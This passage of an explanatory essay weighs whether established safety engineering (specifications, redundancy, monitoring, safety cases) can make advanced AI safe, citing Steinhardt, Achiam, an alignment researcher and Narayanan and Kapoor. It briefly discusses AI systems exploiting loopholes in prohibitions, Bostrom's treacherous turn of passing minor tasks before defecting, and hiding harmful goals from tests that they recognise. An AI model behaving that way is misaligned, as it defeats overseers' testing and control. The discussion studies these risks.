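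The search method also favoured robustness. The initial database search collected papers that mentioned AI or machine learning together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so it could include ordinary work on robust classifiers by people with no interest in the AI risk debate. Later screening removed some of this work by requiring a clear motive of making AI safe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stopped searching in November 2023, left out most unreviewed papers and did not cover forums such as LessWrong, where the AI risk community did much of its work. They acknowledged these limits and said they did not mean to diminish the importance of existential risk.

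One of their observations counts against the charge. Earlier work on training safer agents mainly addressed technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, but in more recent studies researchers have explicitly tried to match machines' rewards to human goals. At least in this part of the field, they moved towards the concern about goals that the framing had supposedly displaced.

The two charges can also both be true, because one concerns the research literature and the other concerns public debate. Neither side has measured what the framing changed. That would require counts from before and after 2015, and the result would depend on what was counted. In an invented example, 10 of 20 safety papers are about goals in one year and 40 of 400 a few years later. The share falls from a half to a tenth, which supports the charge of dilution, but the number quadruples, and somebody who wants the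 problem solved may care more about the number.

### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as a continuation of safety work in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. If the established methods of those fields are enough to make advanced AI safe, little was lost when attention moved from goals to reliability.

Steinhardt described the underlying disagreement in 2022. In what he called the engineering approach, researchers start from the faults of existing systems and ask which will get worse. In the philosophy approach, they reason about the limit of very advanced systems, often with thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip factory. Both sides consider wrong objectives and distribution shift important, but they have different cases in mind. The philosophers expect more data to fix most of the robustness problems of self-driving cars.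 They worry about systems that must generalize from situations where people can supply correct answers to ones where people cannot, even in principle.

Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side but came to think that machine learning researchers greatly underrated the philosophical side. He argued that machine learning systems had repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so engineers who took that history seriously should expect future failures that no present system shows. One reader pointed out that all his evidence for such changes came from experiments and none from philosophy. He answered that both approaches had strengths and that he would give them about equal weight, whereas most researchers relied almost entirely on experiments. He also thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about later ones.

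Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who said he was worried about existential risk, defended established practice more strongly. In 2021 he wrote that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. The next year he called for a written specification of what advanced AI should do, with hundreds of pages on particular applications and the errors people could tolerate in each.

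An alignment researcher replied to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The researcher had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. Colleagues there had built sensors for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's corona, and the sensors had to work the first time. Engineers on such projects know exactly what a device must do and what conditions it will meet. They understand it well enough to predict its behaviour from the properties of its parts. They then run a wide variety of tests and compare the measurements with their predictions. A mismatch can reveal something missing from their model, even if the device passes the test.

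The researcher then imagined asking an AGI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. Nobody in 1994, including Jeff Bezos, could have written a specification for running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed yet. Much of the value of such a system comes from doing things that nobody has thought of, so Achiam's hundreds of pages would not cover them.

Achiam's supporters could answer that a specification need only say what the system must not do. The researcher replied that a clever system would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions it followed to the letter. A system that followed the spirit of the rules would not need a long list, but nobody knows how to build such a system reliably. A reader offered a more practical version, based on Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers describe the outcomes they want to avoid and the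 states in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning would destroy a device, being outdoors in a thunderstorm already counts as a failure. For AI agents, this could mean treating any unsupervised internet connection as a failure, whatever the agent does with it. Engineers would not need to know the agent's goal, but they would have to identify the dangerous states in advance.

Another reply is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can find and fix problems by trial and error. The researcher thought this would still leave a final distribution shift, from a safe test environment to a world where millions of systems can invent things and coordinate. The researcher compared this to testing a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful wouldn't make the full-sized test safe.

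The researcher also distinguished reliability in a particular situation from robustness when the situation changes. A car might work 99.99 per cent of the time on a warm indoor track and hardly at all at high speed in cold rain. Language models could likewise become very reliable at specific tasks while people continue to find jailbreaks for them. The researcher concluded that AI safety desperately needs robustness, which will require a much deeper understanding of how these systems work. The researcher was therefore far from dismissing robustness research as a distraction, but was asking for much more than better scores on distribution-shift benchmarks.

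A reader with experience of large computer networks suggested redundancy. If 99.9 per cent of AI systems behave well, engineers might combine them into something more dependable than any one of them. If three systems each fail independently one time in a thousand, at least two will fail together about three times in a million. But copies of one model are likely to fail together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

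Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, questioned whether anyone would need such extreme guarantees. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on system access. They expected a system that took orders absurdly literally to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. This is a good answer to the paperclip factory but a weaker one to Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a system planning such a turn would pass the minor tasks.

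The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Better isolation, clearer instructions and closer monitoring are all ordinary engineering, and they would probably have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument assumes that developers add such controls before giving a system dangerous access, and two leading companies had not done so. The former physicist had similarly criticized the whole industry, saying that AI companies lacked the ability, culture and time for high-reliability engineering.

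Some established practices are now entering the field, including the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how people construct safety cases for AI, with the aim of producing reusable templates that auditors can check. A safety case could cover goals as well as reliability by including the claim that a system has no harmful hidden goal, but evidence for that claim would be hard to find if the system could recognise tests.
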